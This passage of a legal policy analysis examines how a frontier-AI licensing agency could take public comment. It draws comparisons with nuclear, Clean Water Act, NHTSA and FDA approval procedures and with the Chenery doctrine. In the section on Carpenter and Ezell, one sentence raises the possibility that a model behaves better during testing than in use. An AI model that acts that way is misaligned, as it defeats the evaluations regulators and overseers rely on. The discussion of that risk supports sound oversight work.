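None of the three versions below would require the agency to invite written comments from the general public. Congress would have to add that requirement separately, as it has for some other licenses.

**"No developer may release a frontier model until the agency finds its safety case adequate."** This original version specifies no procedure, so it leads to informal adjudication. The agency could read the safety case, question the developer in private and approve the model without disclosing that an application existed.

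If the statute read "... until the agency, after hearing, finds its safety case adequate," the agency would have to hear at least the developer, and it would probably choose an informal procedure like the EPA's in *Chemical Waste*. It might even rely on written submissions alone, which the Supreme Court accepted under the words "after hearing" in *Florida East Coast*, although that was a rulemaking. Changing the phrase to "after public hearing" would give outsiders a better argument that they must be allowed to speak. If a court revived the *Seacoast* presumption, either phrase could require a formal hearing.

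The wording **"... until the agency, on the record after opportunity for hearing, finds its safety case adequate"** leads to formal adjudication, unless one of the exemptions applies. The biosecurity group could take part if the agency let it intervene. But the agency only has to offer a hearing, so it could approve the model without holding one if nobody with a right to take part disputed the safety case.

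## When do other statutes require comment or a hearing on a single approval?

Congress often gives the public a say in a single license even though the APA doesn't require it. It has done so for nuclear reactors, water pollution, vehicles, pesticides, broadcasting and endangered species. Some of these statutes let anyone submit written comments, while others let a few people become parties to a hearing. Congress could copy any of these approaches for AI, but the reasons for them only partly apply to frontier models.

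### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear licensing gives outsiders the strongest rights. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to "grant a hearing upon the request of any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding, and to admit that person as a party.

The NRC's long-standing rules limit this right. An outsider usually has 60 days from the notice of an application to request a hearing. The request must identify a specific dispute with the application and support it with facts or expert opinion, so a general fear of reactors is not enough. The outsider must also show how the reactor could affect them, though the NRC has traditionally presumed this for people who live within about 50 miles of a new reactor. If the NRC accepts the request, a licensing board takes evidence on the dispute and issues a reasoned decision. The D.C. Circuit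 held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984) that the NRC can't exclude from the hearing an issue that its licensing decision depends on. The Supreme Court held in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that commenting alone had not made Texas a party with a right to sue.

Section 189a also requires a hearing on every construction permit for a commercial power reactor, after 30 days' notice, even if nobody asks for a hearing. The NRC used to hold these mandatory hearings near the end of its review, mainly to question the applicant and NRC staff. In June 2026 it moved them to an early stage and decided to use them to collect the public's views. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026), the agency wanted people to be able to speak "without the encumbrances of seeking a contested hearing".

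An earlier rule, the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), had made this possible when it took effect in May. The NRC reasoned that section 189a requires a hearing but prescribes neither its form nor any findings. It therefore dropped the environmental findings that the presiding officer used to make and stopped applying its rules for adjudications to mandatory reactor hearings. The NRC took no public comment on these changes because the APA exempts rules of agency procedure. It had relied on the same exemption when it removed other hearing rules in 2025.

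The earlier date lets people raise a problem while the staff still has time to look into it. The NRC also expects that the hearing will no longer delay the license. But the staff will not have finished its safety review by then, so nobody at the hearing can criticize its conclusions. An AI agency that took comments on the day it received a safety case would face the same trade-off.

Contested hearings may also change. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) proposed to speed them up, this time with a comment period, which ended on April 2. An executive order of May 2025 requires the agency to finish licensing within 12 to 18 months, and the NRC concedes that its adjudications have often taken much longer. Both sets of changes also respond to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 statute meant to speed up reactor licensing. Yet as of November 2026, the opening words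 of section 189a in the U.S. Code had not changed. A statutory right to a "hearing" can therefore change considerably without any change in its wording.

Section 189a lets the NRC make a license amendment effective before holding a requested hearing if the amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration". Except in emergencies, the NRC takes public comment on whether the amendment meets that test. An AI agency could usefully copy these two narrower provisions for minor updates to an approved model.

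The other provision applies when a company has a combined license to build and operate a plant. The license contains acceptance criteria for the finished plant. The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, and affected people then have 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant meets the criteria. They must present initial evidence that it doesn't and explain the safety consequences. If an AI agency approved a developer's testing framework in advance, outsiders could have a similar chance to show that a particular model had failed the tests, though the notice period would have to be much shorter than 180 days.

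### Water discharge permits

Before issuing a discharge permit under section 402 of the Clean Water Act, the EPA must provide the "opportunity for public hearing" that the First Circuit interpreted in *Seacoast* and *Dominion*. States issue most of these permits under EPA-approved programs, and they too must notify the public of each application and offer a hearing. These provisions do not mention written comments, which the EPA added by regulation in 40 C.F.R. part 124.

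Before the EPA grants a permit, it publishes a draft and a document explaining how staff set the limits. Anyone then has at least 30 days to comment in writing. The EPA must also hold a public hearing, where anyone may speak, if it finds significant public interest in the draft. Commenters must raise every issue they reasonably can before the comment period closes. When the EPA issues the final permit, it must respond to all significant comments and explain any changes from the draft. People who commented can then appeal to the agency's Environmental Appeals Board.

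This procedure serves outsiders well because they can see what the agency plans to do, its reasons, and the underlying facts. The Clean Water Act makes permit applications public, and the EPA's regulations don't let a factory claim confidentiality for the information on the application form or for data about what it discharges. An AI developer would have more reason to ask for secrecy, since a detailed account of how testers tried to get weapons advice from a model could help someone else get that advice.

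### Vehicle exemptions

Car makers certify for themselves that a new model meets the federal safety standards, and normally don't need government approval. A company whose design does not meet a standard can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated this power to NHTSA, "shall publish notice of the application and provide an opportunity to comment". The agency must also publish its reasons for granting an exemption. Most exemptions, including the kind that automated vehicles need, last at most two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period.

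NHTSA's regulations rule out a formal hearing before the decision but let any interested person ask to discuss the application informally with an official (Code of Federal Regulations, *Processing of applications*). The public can inspect the application, the supporting data and notes of informal meetings, except for confidential material (Code of Federal Regulations, *Availability for public inspection*). Neither the statute nor these provisions expressly require NHTSA to answer each significant comment.

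In August 2025, for example, the robotaxi company Zoox asked for exemptions from parts of eight safety standards for a vehicle that has no brake pedal because no human will drive it. Zoox argued that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA (2025) announced the application in September but waited to invite comments until it had enough information to consider the merits. NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on March 11, 2026 (docket NHTSA-2025-0523). The docket included redacted versions of the application, its appendices and Zoox's answers to the agency's questions.

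The agency received 120 comments. The American Council of the Blind backed the application in *Support for Zoox's petition* (2026). The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, opposed it in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). The federation worried that passengers might be trapped after a crash and complained that the application gave too little detail about the conditions in which the vehicle could drive safely. Because the file is redacted, outsiders can't easily tell whether such details are missing or hidden. The federation also argued that NHTSA would in effect be setting a standard for all automated vehicles and should do so by rulemaking.

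On July 31, NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, the conditions include monthly reports on events such as disengagements of the driving system, and a way to order every vehicle to stop. The unions had asked for incident data, but NHTSA was already planning closer oversight of exempted vehicles, so the reporting condition doesn't prove that the comment changed anything.

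Zoox waited a little over eleven months for a decision, including a one-month comment period. But nearly five months passed between the start of the comment period and the decision. Some of that time presumably went into drafting the conditions, so it's unclear how much delay the comments caused. The estimate of a month or two for comments on a safety case could still be too low if the agency finished its own review first.

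The exemption procedure also leaves two gaps that would matter for AI. First, NHTSA can expand what Zoox's vehicles may do through later letters. In its March notice, it promised to publish these letters but did not promise to take comment on them. Second, a company avoids the procedure if it certifies that its vehicles meet the standards. Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla had certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercab robotaxis itself. If an AI statute required comment only on exemptions, developers would have a reason to argue that their models met the ordinary criteria.

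### Other approvals

Some less familiar procedures come closer to what an AI agency would need. A company that wants to transport hazardous materials in a way the rules don't allow can apply for a special permit under another section of Title 49. It must submit a safety analysis, similar to a safety case, that justifies the permit. The Department of Transportation must let the public inspect the analysis and comment on the application, but it doesn't have to release legally protected information.

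The EPA must publish a notice and allow 30 days for comment if an application to register a pesticide involves a new active ingredient or a changed pattern of use. The statute makes the supporting data public only after the EPA has registered the product, which makes it harder to dispute the tests before then. Since about 2009, the EPA has also voluntarily taken comment on its proposed decisions for new active ingredients.

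A "party in interest" who opposes a radio or television license can file a "petition to deny" with the FCC, supported by specific facts and a sworn statement. If the FCC rejects the petition without a hearing, it must give reasons that address every substantial issue. The FCC once limited participation to people who had an economic stake or whose own signal would suffer interference. In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), a case about a Mississippi television station accused of racial bias, the D.C. Circuit held that representatives of the audience could also take part.

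Congress required a 30-day comment period for permits to harm or study endangered species, and it made all information received in the proceeding public at every stage. In *Gerber v. Norton* (2002), the Fish and Wildlife Service had given a housing developer a permit without letting commenters see a map of the land meant to make up for lost squirrel habitat. The D.C. Circuit set the permit aside. An AI developer could lose its approval in the same way if the agency withheld a key evaluation report that a statute required it to publish.

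Congress can require comment without requiring a rule, and medical devices are the clearest example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts types of device into three classes by risk. Until 2012 it had to make a rule to move a type into another class. Congress then let the FDA do this by order, but the agency must still publish a proposed order, consult an expert panel and consider comments in a public docket. These steps apply when the FDA reclassifies a type of device, but it approves individual drugs and devices without a general comment period.

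The table compares these procedures. Even where it lists no express duty to answer comments, a court might overturn a decision that ignored a serious problem raised in them.

| Decision | Who may take part | Time | What they can read | Must the agency answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor license, contested hearing | People whose interests it may affect and who raise a specific dispute | Usually 60 days to ask for a hearing | Application, minus protected information | Yes, on the disputed issues |
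| Reactor construction permit, mandatory hearing | Members of the public, under the 2026 policy | 30 days' notice of the hearing | Application, minus protected information | No express duty |
| Water discharge permit | Anyone | At least 30 days | Application, draft permit and explanation | Yes, all significant comments |
| Vehicle exemption | Anyone | No statutory minimum; 30 days for Zoox | Application, minus confidential parts | No express duty, but it must publish reasons |
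| Hazardous materials special permit | Anyone | No statutory minimum | Safety analysis, minus protected information | No express duty |
| Pesticide with a new active ingredient | Anyone interested | 30 days | Notice of the application; data after registration | No express duty |
| Radio or television license | Parties in interest, including audience representatives | At least 30 days | Application | Yes, all substantial issues in a petition |
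| Endangered-species permit | Anyone interested | 30 days | All information received | No express duty |
| Device reclassification | Anyone | No statutory minimum | Proposed order and summary of the evidence | It must consider comments |

### Do the reasons carry over to AI?

Several of these approvals are for things, such as reactors and factories, whose risks fall mostly on the people nearby. Those people may also know things about local conditions that the agency doesn't. Everyone shares the risk from a frontier model, so a person who asked for a hearing would struggle to show a special interest. This is a good argument against copying the nuclear hearing, but a weaker one against public comment, which requires no special interest. Outside researchers who have broken the safeguards of similar models also have knowledge that the agency may lack. And Congress gave the public 30 days to comment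 on new pesticides, even though pesticides are sold nationwide.

Reactors and factories also last for decades, so a few months of public process take up little of their useful life. A comment period would take up much more of a frontier model's useful life, and rival companies might file long objections just to cause delay. But a release of weights is irreversible, so it lasts longer than any reactor license. The argument about delay is stronger for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, since the agency could order the developer to switch it off if a later comment revealed a problem.

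Vehicle exemptions, special permits and endangered-species permits allow exceptions to a general rule. If the public could comment on the rule, it seems fair to let them comment on a company's request to depart from it. A developer seeking an ordinary AI approval would be claiming to meet the standard, not asking for an exception. But if the standard is only that a safety case must be "adequate", each developer has to propose its own threshold and tests. Zoox did much the same when it argued that a vehicle without the usual controls was as safe as one with them. Baker Donelson advises manufacturers seeking such approvals to prepare "safety-case-style documentation", and a House committee's draft bill from May 2026 would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles.

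The case for comment on single approvals depends a lot on how detailed the agency's criteria are. If the agency had already taken public comment on a risk threshold and required tests, a comment period for each model would add less, though outsiders could still catch a badly run test. If it adopted no criteria, the public could argue about how much risk is acceptable only by commenting on individual applications. Comment would be well worth a month's delay in that case, at least for models with significant new capabilities. Congress could limit the requirement to these models and to releases of weights, much as it requires comment on pesticides only for new ingredients and changed uses.

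### A sentence for the example statute

Congress could add comment to the example statute with one sentence:

> Before deciding on an application, the agency shall publish the safety case, except for legally protected information, accept written comments from anyone for 30 days, and answer the significant comments when it publishes its decision.

The word "anyone" avoids disputes about whose interests a model affects. Requiring the agency to publish the safety case itself would prevent it from inviting comments on a short summary instead. The duty to answer comments comes from the EPA's rules for water permits and would force the agency to explain approvals as well as refusals. The fixed comment period would also ease the First Amendment concern about delay, although Congress would need to set a separate deadline for the decision.

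The sentence does not contain the word "hearing", so nobody could use it to demand a trial-type proceeding. The approval would also remain an order under *Neustar*. But the sentence would apply only when a developer filed an application. If the agency let developers update approved models without a new application, a model could change a great deal after the public had commented on it.

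## How does the FDA approve drugs and devices without public comment?

The FDA can approve a new drug without public comment because the approval is a license for one company's product, and Congress gave that company a right to a hearing but did not require a comment period for anyone else. The rules for high-risk medical devices are much the same. Outsiders can speak at an advisory committee meeting, if the FDA holds one, or file a petition. An AI statute modelled on the drug law would also allow approval without public comment, though proposals for an "FDA for AI" usually focus on the agency's testing requirements and its power to refuse approval.

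### From filing to decision

Compass Pathways, which is developing the psychedelic psilocybin to treat depression, completed its application in November 2026. According to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, the application relies on two phase 3 trials (the large trials that companies run last) and one earlier trial, with a total of more than 1,000 participants. The FDA already knew about the trials, because a company must file its plans with the agency before it tests a new drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell note that the agency sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely.

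Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market without an approved application. The company must submit full reports of the drug's safety and effectiveness studies, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review the application. They often reanalyze the raw patient data, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites.

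The FDA must refuse a drug unless the company has shown that it is safe and there is "substantial evidence" that it works. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) quotes the definition of that evidence, which requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* explains that such a study has to separate the drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and the natural course of the disease. The FDA long expected two of these trials by default, but AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises* reports that Marty Makary, the commissioner until May 2026, cut the number to one.

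Under section 355, the agency "shall" issue an order approving the drug if no ground for refusal applies. The statute itself therefore makes the approval an order, and a company with good enough evidence is entitled to it.

The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide unless the company agrees to more time, but a standard review takes 10 to 12 months. If the FDA can't approve the application, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests fixes. The company can then submit a revised application or ask for a hearing, according to McDermott's *How CRL publication could reshape sponsor disclosures*. Section 355 doesn't give a patient group or a rival scientist a similar right to a hearing on the drug's approval.

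### High-risk devices

Devices such as heart valves go through a similar process under section 360e of title 21. The company must give "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective. This test is more flexible than the one for drugs because the FDA can accept valid scientific evidence other than controlled trials. The agency again has 180 days to decide, and it can send the application to a panel of outside experts.

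Unlike the drug statute, section 360e lets "any interested person" petition for review after the FDA approves a device, either at a formal hearing or by an expert committee. The agency can reject a petition for a hearing if it lacks good cause. A similar right for AI would be useful mainly for models that the developer could still switch off.

### What stays secret, and until when

People can't comment on an application they don't know about. Before approval, section 314.430 of the FDA's regulations bars the agency from revealing that a drug application exists, unless someone has already publicly disclosed or acknowledged it. For example, a trade publication reported in November 2026 that the nonprofit Usona Institute had filed an application for psilocybin. Psychiatric Times found that neither Usona nor the FDA would confirm the report.

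The data in an application generally stay confidential until approval, even if the company has announced that it applied. The FDA may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data if the public needs it to consider a pending issue, for instance at an advisory committee meeting. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025) adds that the agency treats a "substantial amount" of what companies submit as confidential commercial information, even when it isn't a trade secret.

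The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information without legal authority. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. But the act allows disclosures that another law authorizes, so Congress could permit an AI agency to publish parts of a safety case that would otherwise be secret.

The FDA publishes much more after approval. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency must post its main review documents within 30 days, including a summary of any disagreements among the reviewers. For a high-risk device, it publishes a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data. Outsiders can use these documents to criticize the decision or prepare for the next one, but the product may already be on sale.

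### The dispute over rejection letters

For years the FDA published its rejection letters, called complete response letters, only if it later approved the drug, so companies could give their own version of a rejection. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases in 2015 and found that the releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14 percent. The FDA says companies left out its requests for a new safety or effectiveness trial about 40 percent of the time.

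In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs that it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of these were already public. In September, the FDA released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly.

In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to warn companies before publishing their rejection letters and give them 10 days to contest the release, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. The agency stopped publishing the letters that month but posted 14 more in July, days after confirming the pause, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. By August 13, the FDA's database held 458 letters, according to IntuitionLabs'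 *FDA Complete Response Letters Dataset*. On November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have paused publication again.

The FDA may also have lacked the power to publish some of the letters. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites the Freedom of Information Act, the drug statute and the agency's own disclosure rules as authority. But the disclosure rules bar the FDA from revealing that an unannounced application exists, and publishing a letter rejecting the application reveals that. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violated the rules and the APA, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Even CSPI (2026), a consumer group that wants the FDA to disclose more, calls the current legal basis unclear.

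The FDA would normally have to take public comment to change its disclosure rules. It planned to propose a new rule in October 2026, according to BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026), and Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority before he left. An AI statute could avoid this dispute by listing the documents the agency must publish, including its reasons for refusing a model.

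### Advisory committees

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice on a difficult application. The meetings are normally open, and FDA rules require at least an hour for the public to speak. People can usually also submit written comments. But the agency often posts its briefing documents only two business days before the meeting, which leaves little time to check a statistical analysis.

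Before it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either consult a committee or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. This leaves the choice largely to the agency. Daval and colleagues found in a 2023 *JAMA Health Forum* study that committee meetings on human drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug center at the time said he wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs.

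The FDA usually follows its committees' advice. In the same study, its decisions matched 88 percent of committee votes between 2010 and 2021. The agency approved the drug after 97 percent of favorable votes but refused approval after only 67 percent of unfavorable ones. A committee's objection therefore makes approval much less likely but does not prevent it.

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known example. Its maker, Biogen, had run two large trials with conflicting results. In November 2020, an advisory committee considered whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, and three committee members resigned.

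The FDA approved the drug on grounds that the committee had not considered. It granted accelerated approval, reasoning that the drug would probably slow the disease because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain. At the meeting, an FDA official had said that the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence that patients benefited. People who spoke at the public hearing therefore had no real chance to address the eventual reason for approval. A comment requirement would not fully solve this problem unless the agency had to reopen comments when it changed its reasoning.

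Medicare did take public comment on whether to pay for the drug, because its statute requires comment on national coverage decisions. It received more than 10,000 comments and in April 2022 limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

### Citizen petitions

Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or not take an action, and anyone else can comment on the petition. The agency must respond within 180 days (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026), but its rules let it respond by explaining that it needs more time.

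Outsiders mostly use petitions to challenge products or policies they already know about. For instance, Rosentreter's *Pro-life orgs urge transparency, accuracy in FDA abortion drug review* reports that in late 2026 the American Association of Pro-Life Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the Charlotte Lozier Institute asked the FDA to invite outside experts into its safety review of the abortion drug mifepristone. A group could also petition against a drug before approval, but it would have to learn of the application and write its objections without seeing the file.

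Companies can use petitions to hold up competitors. Congress responded in 2007 by forbidding the FDA to delay approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. An AI statute could treat objections from rival developers the same way.

### Where frontier AI fits the FDA model badly

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA's system depends on conditions that frontier AI may not yet meet. One is that the FDA usually regulates a fixed product. A patient who takes an approved drug gets the same molecule as the people in the trials, so the agency can combine data from thousands of patients. But a developer or customer can train an AI model further, or connect it to software that makes it more capable. An AI regulator would have to decide when the altered model needs a new approval and how far the old test results still apply.

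An unapproved drug also does little harm on a laboratory shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run as well as before release.

Carpenter and Ezell are more worried about the evidence. Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and have established ways to estimate how likely they are. Regulators have no comparable data on AI catastrophes and may not have thought of some of the ways one could happen. Red-teaming mostly covers dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than it does in use.

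Clinical trials have limits too. If a side effect occurs in none of 1,000 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval still includes rates up to about 3 in 1,000, far above the one-in-ten-million objective in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The FDA accepts that some rare harms will appear only after approval, and it can then change the label or withdraw the drug. This approach works much less well if the rare harm is a catastrophe, so an AI safety case has to rely less on counting observed harms and more on argument.

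The FDA can also more easily check that tests take place. Clinical trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, whereas an AI developer can test a model privately and may not document everything. Even so, oversight of drug companies is patchy once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

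Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval of AI models. The 1906 drug law let the government act only against products already on the market. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators might likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them, although Carpenter and Ezell concede that a severe accident could happen before regulators had learned enough.

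### Is confidential review worth copying?

The best argument for the FDA's approach is that its experts can examine everything, including manufacturing secrets that a company would never publish, and can negotiate changes in private. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, told MedCity News that revealing even the existence of an application could expose valuable information with no offsetting safety benefit. Public participation also does not always make an agency more cautious. In July 2026, an FDA advisory committee voted to let pharmacies use several peptides in custom-made drugs. FDA staff had advised against this because of safety concerns, but the health department later drafted a policy allowing it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026).

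Critics reply that secrecy also hides poor decisions. After the aducanumab approval, congressional investigators found that the FDA had not properly documented some of its contacts with Biogen. Outsiders can't easily tell who makes the decisions, either. Under Makary, a council of political appointees oversaw some fast-tracked drug reviews, though BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* reports that the council had gone dormant by November 2026.

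Publishing decisions afterwards answers part of this criticism. Analysts interviewed in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think that companies have become more candid about rejections since the FDA published its rejection letters, although one had seen no formal study of the effect. Scott Gottlieb said that the FDA did not publish the letters when he was commissioner because redacting them would take so many staff, not because industry objected.

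The case for closed review seems weaker for AI than for drugs. Drug companies involve outside scientists and must by federal law register most later-stage trials in a public database, so outsiders can scrutinize a lot of the work before the FDA receives an application. If an AI developer has tested its model in private, the approval process may be the first time anyone independent looks at the results.

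Public comment might also be more useful for AI. Nobody could repeat Compass's trials during a 30-day comment period, but an outside laboratory with access to a model could repeat many of the developer's tests in that time. For models with significant new capabilities, an AI agency could at least announce the application and put the safety case before an independent panel that hears from the public. Congress would have to make the panel mandatory, because the agency could skip most meetings if it only had to explain why.

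## Can an agency set safety standards by deciding cases one at a time?

An agency can usually develop its safety standards by deciding applications one at a time, without taking public comment on the standards. Courts have allowed this since 1947. The main exceptions are when a statute requires a rule, when a new standard upsets people's reasonable reliance on an old one, and when an agency announces a standard in one case but applies it only to later cases. Under the example statute, the agency could probably adopt the one-in-ten-million risk threshold in its first approval and cite that decision in later ones.

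### From Chenery to Bell Aerospace

The doctrine comes from a dispute about shares in a company that owned utilities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve the company's plan to reorganize. While plans were pending, the managers bought preferred stock that they expected to exchange for stock in the new company. No law or SEC rule forbade the purchases, and the SEC did not accuse the managers of dishonesty, but it refused to let them profit.

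In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court rejected the managers' argument that the SEC could only make a general rule for future reorganizations. It reasoned that an agency may face a problem it did not foresee, may know too little to turn its tentative view into a rule, or may find that the problem varies too much for any rule to cover. The Court therefore left the choice between a rule and an order "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". It said agencies should use rules as much as possible, but did not require them to.

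Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Chenery*, mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience "in solving a problem with which it had never before been confronted". People could make the same complaint about an AI agency's first approval. Lawson and Postell (2024) call the usual interpretation of *Chenery* a "serious overreading" and think lawmaking through individual cases raises constitutional problems. They point out that only four justices joined the opinion. But a unanimous Court repeated the general principle in 2025, so an agency can rely on it for now.

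*Chenery* did not deal with the APA. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about how the two fit together. In an earlier case involving Excelsior Underwear, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) had decided that employers must give unions a list of workers' names and addresses before a union election. It had invited selected employer groups and unions to comment but had not followed section 553. It also excused Excelsior and applied the requirement only to elections ordered at least 30 days after its decision. When the NLRB later ordered Wyman-Gordon to hand over a list, the company refused, arguing that the requirement was an invalid rule.

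Six of the nine justices agreed that the NLRB should have used rulemaking. Four of the six still voted to enforce the order, because the NLRB had directed Wyman-Gordon itself to produce the list, which it had the power to do in an individual case. The other three justices thought the requirement was a legitimate part of the *Excelsior* decision, so the company lost by seven votes to two. Justice Harlan complained in dissent that an agency could now evade the APA whenever it liked and still make the industry comply.

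The Court returned to the issue in *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974), a case about whether buyers at an aerospace plant could unionize. It held that the NLRB could announce new principles while deciding a case. Buyers' duties differed so much between companies that a general standard would have been of little use. The Court added that relying on individual cases could sometimes be an abuse of discretion, but it did not find one there.

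### A million e-cigarettes

The Supreme Court most recently considered this approach in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), which involved an approval regime with some of the problems a new AI regime would have. A 2009 statute prohibits the sale of a new tobacco product unless the FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes, which were already on the market. It gave companies time to apply, and a court eventually set a deadline of September 9, 2020.

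More than 500 companies applied, for over 6.5 million products. In its first wave of decisions, the FDA rejected 320 applicants, which had applied to sell about 1.2 million products. Two of them, which made flavored liquids, claimed that the FDA had changed its evidentiary standard after they applied.

They had some reason to think so. In 2018 the FDA had told companies that it would not require any specific studies, and its 2019 guidance indicated that it might accept literature reviews and other weaker evidence. Under an internal memo from July 2021, however, an application had a "fatal flaw" if it included neither a randomized trial nor a study that followed the same users over time. The FDA issued a more flexible memo in August but withdrew it eight days later. It then rejected the two companies' applications for lacking strong evidence that sweet flavors had benefits over tobacco flavors.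 The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements.

The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision. It first asked whether the FDA had changed its position, because an agency that does so must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider whether people had seriously relied on the old position. The Court found no improper change on the main points, partly because the guidance had been noncommittal. The FDA had never promised to accept weak evidence, and the comparison with tobacco flavors was a "predictable outgrowth" of its earlier advice. The Court also accepted the FDA's statement that it had not used the internal memos when it reviewed applications, because the companies had not made a strong showing of bad faith.

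The FDA did worse on marketing plans, in which companies explained how they would keep their products away from children. It had called these plans "critical" and then declined to read them "for the sake of efficiency". The FDA no longer disputed that this was an error but argued that reading the plans would have made no difference. The Court sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit, which had applied too strict a test for harmless errors. An AI agency would run a similar risk if it asked developers for a plan to monitor their models and then ignored it.

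The Court did not decide whether the FDA should have set its evidence requirements through notice and comment, because the companies had raised the issue only in passing and it was outside the question the Court had agreed to hear. In a footnote, the Fifth Circuit had suggested that rejecting flavored products in bulk amounted to a ban, which would need public comment under the tobacco statute. In 2019, the FDA had proposed a rule on the contents of applications, but it did not finish the rule until October 2021, after the first denials.

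So it remains unsettled whether many similar refusals can amount to a rule. An AI agency would probably receive only a few applications a year, which would make such a pattern harder to prove.

### When courts intervene

A new standard announced in a case nearly always applies to something the applicant has already done. The Court in *Chenery* accepted this but required weighing the harm of applying the standard retroactively against the harm of a result that conflicts with the statute. The D.C. Circuit weighed these harms in *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. NLRB* (1972) and refused to enforce an NLRB order for the period before the employer had notice of the new standard. According to a passage quoted by the legal database Syfert, courts weigh these harms themselves and owe the agency no special deference.

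A developer that has not yet released its model would find it hard to win on this ground, because it can retrain the model and apply again, so a stricter standard mostly delays it. A developer whose approved model is up for renewal has a better argument, since it may have signed up customers and built products expecting the old standard to continue. In *Wages and White Lion*, the Court contrasted the e-cigarette companies with an industry that had relied on one policy for decades.

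Fair notice matters more when an agency wants to punish someone. A court would be reluctant to let the agency fine a developer for violating a threshold that the developer could not have known about. The law is less clear on how much notice due process requires before an agency refuses an application, a question the Court left open in the e-cigarette case.

Some courts have gone further. In *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1981), an Oregon car dealer had repossessed cars from customers who fell behind on their loans and credited them with only the cars' wholesale value. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found this unfair, but the Ninth Circuit set aside the FTC's order because the agency was changing the law for everyone and should have made a rule. According to Carroll's paper, also titled *Ford Motor Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, the practice was standard in the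 industry, and the FTC had a rulemaking open at the time.

Taken literally, the court's reasoning in *Ford* would prevent agencies from ever setting an important precedent. In a published dissent, a judge who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that the ruling contradicted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Later panels have read *Ford* narrowly, as a case about agencies that use an individual decision to bypass a pending rulemaking or amend a recent rule. An AI agency would be most vulnerable to a challenge based on *Ford* if it proposed a test threshold for comment and then began enforcing it before addressing the comments.

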